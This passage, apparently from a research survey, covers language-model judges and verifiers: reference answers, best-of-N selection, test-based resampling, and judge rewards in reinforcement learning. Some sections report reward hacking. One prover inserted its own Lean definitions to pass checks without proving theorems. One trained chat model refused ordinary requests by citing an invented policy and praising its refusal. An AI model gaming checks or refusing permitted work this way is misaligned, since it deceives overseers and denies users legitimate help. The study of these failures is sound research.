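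Whether a reference is correct matters more than who wrote it. Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and compared several kinds of reference. Averaged over the five judges, κ was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked, 0.46 with no reference, and 0.21 with references that the researchers had edited to contain an error. Some judges noticed the error and overruled the reference, but usually they marked right answers wrong.

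The reference answers in MT-Bench, which GPT-4 wrote, were wrong or badly argued for 15 of the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions. One drops a minus sign and so gives the area of the triangle with corners (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3.

Human references help judges partly because the graders used the same references and were told to treat them as correct even if they saw an error. For example, one question asks for the ratio of a class of bonds to the value of the assets behind it. The reference first subtracts a $20.35 million share that the lender must keep, which gives 34.5%, whereas dividing directly gives 33.3%. A judge that hasn't seen the reference may reasonably accept 33.3%, which counts as a mistake because the graders' labels follow the reference. With the reference, the judge knows which convention the graders used.

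### The same split in mathematics and code

Results on finance questions with written explanations may not carry over to competition mathematics or programming, and the 40 MT-Bench questions are too few to be conclusive. The closest mathematical equivalent comes from Chen, Wei and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5-72B usually preferred its own wrong answer to another model's right one. Its accuracy was far below chance, but only on pairs where the wrong answer was its own.

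Research-level proofs are too hard for most current judges, and a small test suggests that ordinary judging fails badly on them. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used 21 proofs, 10 of them with a planted flaw. The ordinary language-model judges missed every planted flaw in all three trials, and they also rejected some valid proofs on pedantic grounds. They had a strong tendency to accept convincing proofs and weren't just guessing, since coin flipping would miss all ten flaws only about once in a thousand tries.

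A system that checked each step strictly found all ten flaws and accepted 8 of the 11 valid proofs. It rejected one of the other three because it applied a definition literally where the human expert had relied on an unstated convention. The researchers built the system and chose the proofs themselves, and they did not test whether any of the judges could prove the theorems. The result shows that judges can fail on very hard material, but it does not show that they failed because they could not solve the problems.

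*Coding Triangle* (2025) asked models whether test cases for programming problems were correct, meaning that the expected output follows from the input. QwQ-32B was right about up to 90% of the official test cases, and its accuracy hardly changed with the difficulty of the problem. This is weak evidence that a model can judge code for problems it would struggle to solve, because all the official cases are correct. The 90% is therefore a true positive rate, and a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The models' own test cases are more informative because some of them were wrong. Most of the misjudgments on these were wrong cases that the model accepted, repeating the mistakes it had made when it wrote them.

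## Judges used to select answers and to train models

In best-of-N selection, a judge's mistakes affect which answer the user gets. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for a simple version. A model samples N answers to one problem, the judge accepts or rejects each, and the system returns an accepted answer at random. If the judge rejects all N, the system returns nothing, which counts as a failure.

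Let p be the chance that a single answer is right. The chance that an answer is right and the judge accepts it is a = p × TPR. The chance that the judge accepts an answer at all is s = a + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR). The system then returns a right answer with probability

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The fraction a/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, as in the filtering formula, and more sampling doesn't change it. The rest of the formula is the probability that the judge accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. The probability of success therefore never exceeds a/s. The table applies the formula to an invented model that answers a problem correctly 30% of the time.

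| Judge | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 30.0% | 76.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Accepts 90% of right and 20% of wrong answers | 27.0% | 57.9% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| Accepts 90% of right and 10% of wrong answers | 27.0% | 64.3% | 79.3% | 79.4% |
| Accepts 45% of right and 10% of wrong answers | 13.5% | 39.5% | 64.2% | 65.9% |

Sixteen sampled answers almost always include a right one, but with a judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers, the system returns a right one only about two-thirds of the time. Halving the judge's false acceptances raises the limit on the system's accuracy to 79.4%. If the judge also accepts half as many right answers, the limit falls back to 65.9%, because the judge affects it only through the ratio between the two acceptance rates. The stricter judge also needs more samples to approach that limit.

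False rejections do the most damage when there are few answers to choose from. In one of Iyengar's tests, a language model checked software patches written by an AI agent. With one patch per problem, discarding patches the checker rated below 0.5 cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

The limit is also lowest on hard problems. If the invented model is right only 5% of the time, the judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones can't raise the model's accuracy above about 19%.

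Real judges can be much more lenient than these. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on 500 competition mathematics problems, each with 100 answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On average, the judges accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. Using these judges to select answers raised accuracy only from about 78% to about 81%.

A majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, changed the share of problems solved by at most 0.3 points. It raised acceptance to 95.5% for right answers and 53.4% for wrong ones. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so the votes mostly repeated the same mistakes. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges shared fewer mistakes, and using nine calls instead of one raised the share solved by up to 4.8 points.

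A judge that gives scores can avoid part of the limit, because the system can return the highest-scoring answer instead of a random accepted one. With a score combined from many judges and reward models, the top-scoring answer was right on 86 to 93% of the 500 mathematics problems, depending on the number of answers. On GPQA, with the same score, the top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, less often than with a single judge call.

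### Resampling code against imperfect tests

Unit tests also accept some wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. They sampled at least 200 programs per exercise from each model, used the original tests as the verifier, and checked the programs that passed against HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests for the same exercises. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

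Programs by weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests but fail the larger set. In some cases, GPT-4o's first attempt was right more often than a weaker model's programs that had passed the original tests, so the weaker model can't match GPT-4o by resampling, however many programs it writes.

In the formula, extra samples never lower the chance of returning a right answer, but they can do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right program a reward of 1, each wrong one a penalty, and 0 when nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, even though they did not penalize computation. The models solved the easy exercises within a few attempts, and a passing program was more often wrong on the hard ones that remained. For some models the share of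 wrong programs rose slowly, and more attempts were worthwhile.

Iyengar found what looks like the opposite pattern on the same exercises. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by GPT-4o. Both results can hold because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then at Iyengar's rates about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. Strong models' mistakes are harder to catch, as in *Variation in Verification*, but strong models make so few that their accepted answers are still more reliable.

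These experiments used tests written by people, and the researchers assumed the tests never reject a correct program. The limit applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers, including a language-model judge.

### Judges choosing among ten answers

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language-model judges select answers, using a benchmark called JETTS. Generator models with 6.7 to 72 billion parameters wrote ten answers to each problem in mathematics, code and instruction following. One was the greedy answer, which a model writes by always choosing its most likely next word, and the other nine were random samples. The better of the two judging methods compared the answers in pairs, which takes 45 comparisons per problem, and kept the answer with the most wins.

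JETTS scores a judge by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

helpfulness = (judge's accuracy − greedy accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − greedy accuracy)

Suppose the greedy answers are right on 60% of problems, at least one of the ten answers is right on 80%, and the judge's choices are right on 65%. The judge's helpfulness score is then 0.25. A negative score means that the judge's choices are right less often than the greedy answers.

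Averaged over all three subjects, Skywork-Critic-70B, the best of the ten judges, scored 0.177, compared with 0.113 for the best scalar reward model and −0.193 for random choice. Four judges scored below zero. Most judges improved results slightly in mathematics and worsened them on code. Judges that were larger relative to the generator helped more in mathematics, but relative size made no difference on code. No judge reliably beat a majority vote over final answers on the mathematics sets where Zhou and colleagues could take one.

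JETTS also separated judges that scored similarly on RewardBench. The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic was only about 4 points behind the 70-billion-parameter version on RewardBench, but its helpfulness on JETTS was 0.039. All ten answers in JETTS come from the same model, so style is less of a clue than on RewardBench.

Some of these judges write critiques, which a generator could use to correct its answer. Zhou and colleagues let the generators revise their greedy answers for up to nine rounds, but no judge's critiques led to better results than both the greedy answers and selection among ten samples. The team read more than 100 revisions and found that some judges praised wrong solutions for being easy to follow. Others demanded small style changes to solutions that were already correct, and the revision sometimes made the answer wrong.

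None of the ten judges in JETTS has a thinking mode. Thinking judges did far better than the others on CodeJudgeBench, so JETTS probably understates how well newer judges can do on code. JETTS is also weak evidence about written reasoning, because Skywork-Critic, which doesn't write critiques, did about as well as SFR-Judge-70B, which does.

### Solving more or checking more

The best-of-N gains in *Generative Verifiers* came from comparing methods on the same number of solutions, which leaves out the cost of the critiques. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared a critique-writing judge with majority voting on the same budget. With S solutions and V critiques of each, the cost in units of one solution is

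S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a critique relative to a solution. Their trained judges could write critiques twice as long as the solutions, so λ = 2. Checking 4 solutions with 32 critiques each then costs as much as writing 260 solutions and taking a vote.

The table shows how much more computation a judge needed than voting did to reach its best result, and what the judge gained with a larger budget.

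| Model that solved and judged | Test | To match voting | Gain with more computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained as a judge | MATH | 8 times | 3.8% at 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained as a judge | MATH | 64 times | 5.4% at 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | MATH | 4 times | 1.7% at 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, untrained | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% at 16 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained as a judge | AIME 2024 | 16 times | nearly doubled at 256 times |

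When computation was limited, generating more solutions was a better use of it than judging them in every case. For the small Llama model, however, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. A judge could then do better by finding a correct answer that only a few solutions had reached. This matters most on hard problems, such as those from AIME, an American math competition. The MATH results come from 128 problems, so a gain of 1.7% is about two problems, and the smallest gains could be due to chance.

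Singhi and colleagues also estimated how best to split a budget C between solutions and critiques for the small Llama model on MATH. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of critiques per solution grew in proportion to C^0.39. With 16 times the budget, a developer would generate about five times as many solutions and about three times as many critiques of each.

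The best split also depends on the judge. With the eight judges in Iyengar's data, calling one judge per answer came within 0.1 points of the best allocation on the mathematics problems, but fell 2.6 points short of it on GPQA. Iyengar recommends measuring a judge's errors on a small set of labelled problems before deciding how to allocate the rest of the budget.

Majority voting selects the most common short final answer. Proofs and programs don't have such answers, so choosing among them requires tests, a formal checker or a judge.

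### Why most training uses answer keys and tests

When developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, each reward for a wrong answer makes similar answers more likely. The model may come to produce mainly answers that the judge wrongly accepts, which researchers call reward hacking. Selecting answers with a judge doesn't change the generator, so the judge keeps receiving the same kinds of wrong answers.

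Answer keys and unit tests are much harder to exploit than a reasoning judge because confident prose doesn't affect their results. They also take little compute, while a reasoning judge has to write an analysis of every answer the model produces in training. Most reinforcement learning on mathematics and code therefore uses automatic checks. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports that earlier attempts to replace tests with learned reward models often led to unstable training and reward hacking. Training with CodeScaler, a scalar reward model, on 44,000 problems without test cases raised a model's score by 14.64 points over the starting model, but this doesn't show what a reasoning judge would add.

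Another way to deal with missing tests is to generate them. In *Code-A1* (2026), one model writes programs and a second writes tests for them. The second model earns rewards for valid tests that expose faults earlier tests missed. The reward still comes from running code, so the system doesn't need a judge to evaluate the programs.

For proofs, developers can use the Lean checker. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes rewards based on individual steps as well as on the whole proof. But a formal check can have gaps too. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), the model could add its own commands and definitions to a proof, and learned to use them to pass the check without proving the theorem. The developers wrote a program to detect this cheating and resumed training from an earlier point, after which it largely stopped.

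Lean can check only proofs written in its own language, but most mathematicians write in ordinary prose. Training a model to write prose proofs requires a judge, because an answer key can check at most the final result.

### Training a judge of proofs

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe such a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to sound proofs with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to fatally flawed ones.

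The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults it finds and gives one of the three scores. In reinforcement learning, if its output has the right format, its reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the experts' score. For example, if the experts gave a proof 0 and the verifier gives 0.5, the reward is 0.5.

As in RM-R1, the verifier's reward does not depend on whether its analysis is sound, so it can earn full marks for scoring a flawed proof 0 because of a fault it invented. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's analyses, then trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade multiplies the verifier's reward, so an analysis graded 0 earns nothing, even if the score is correct.

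With this addition, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier gave these grades, and training had rewarded the verifier for high ones, so some of the rise may reflect the meta-verifier's mistakes.

The verifier then supplied the rewards for training a proof writer. Shao and colleagues also made the writer assess its own proof, because models asked to do this tended to claim that flawed proofs were correct. The proof's score makes up 0.76 of the reward and the quality of the self-assessment makes up 0.24. The writer receives 1 for a correct proof that it recognises as correct, 0.24 for a worthless proof whose failure it correctly explains, and nothing for a worthless proof that it calls perfect.

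As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues generated many analyses of each new proof and had the meta-verifier check any that reported a fault. A proof received the lowest score if enough of the analyses giving it that score passed this check, and a 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported faults. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the team reports that the resulting labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

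The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. The results required a very large search, which started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem before the first revision. They show that training with a judge's rewards can work on proofs, but they don't separate the verifier's contribution from those of the starting model and the search.

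Other developers have since used similar methods. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes using a grader that follows a rubric to train a small model to write proofs. The developers had to balance the grader's agreement with people against its speed, since a slow grader delays the whole training run. People still help with grading, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), on training Nvidia's Nemotron for olympiad mathematics, thanks five people for doing so.

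### When the trained model games the judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether reasoning judges are harder to exploit. The tasks were general chatbot requests, which have no answer key, so they used a large reasoning model, GPT-OSS-120B, to score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9 as a reference. They then trained small Qwen3 judges to predict these scores. Some gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the large model's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning.

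After training, judges with and without reasoning agreed with the reference about equally well. On a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 85.9 and 89.3.

Reasoning and non-reasoning judges had very different effects as rewards. Liu and colleagues trained three small chat models on the judges' scores and used GPT-OSS-120B as a reference to score the results. With non-reasoning judges, the chat models earned ever higher scores from the judge used to train them, but their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, even when the judge had 4 billion parameters and agreed with the reference slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge did.

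Scores rose sharply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps, but the answers did not improve. The researchers read more than 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way. The model refused ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, by citing a policy it had invented, and then added a note praising its refusal. GPT-OSS-120B gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against such refusals. GPT-4.1 also preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers about 90% of the time on a creative-writing test.

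The reasoning judges' advantage depended on how they were trained and how long they reasoned. Judges that learned by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating the reference model's reasoning, led to the same falling scores as non-reasoning judges. Giving a non-reasoning judge rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B improved its agreement but led to the same falling scores. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning gave better results than those that wrote 200 or 43.

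These results apply only partly to mathematics and code. With an answer key or adequate tests, a refusal gets no reward, however well the model justifies it. The experiment doesn't measure whether reasoning judges are harder to fool about correctness, because its reference was another judge's opinion. For proofs and untested code, the more relevant finding is that judges with nearly equal accuracy on a fixed test can have very different effects in training. A high score from a stronger judge doesn't rule out reward hacking, so the trained model's answers need a separate check, such as the mathematicians' grading in DeepSeekMath-V2.

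Separating an answer from the model's comments on it may also help. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the verifier scores the proof without seeing the proof-generating model's self-assessment, so praise in that assessment can't raise the proof's score. The proof itself could still contain persuasive claims.
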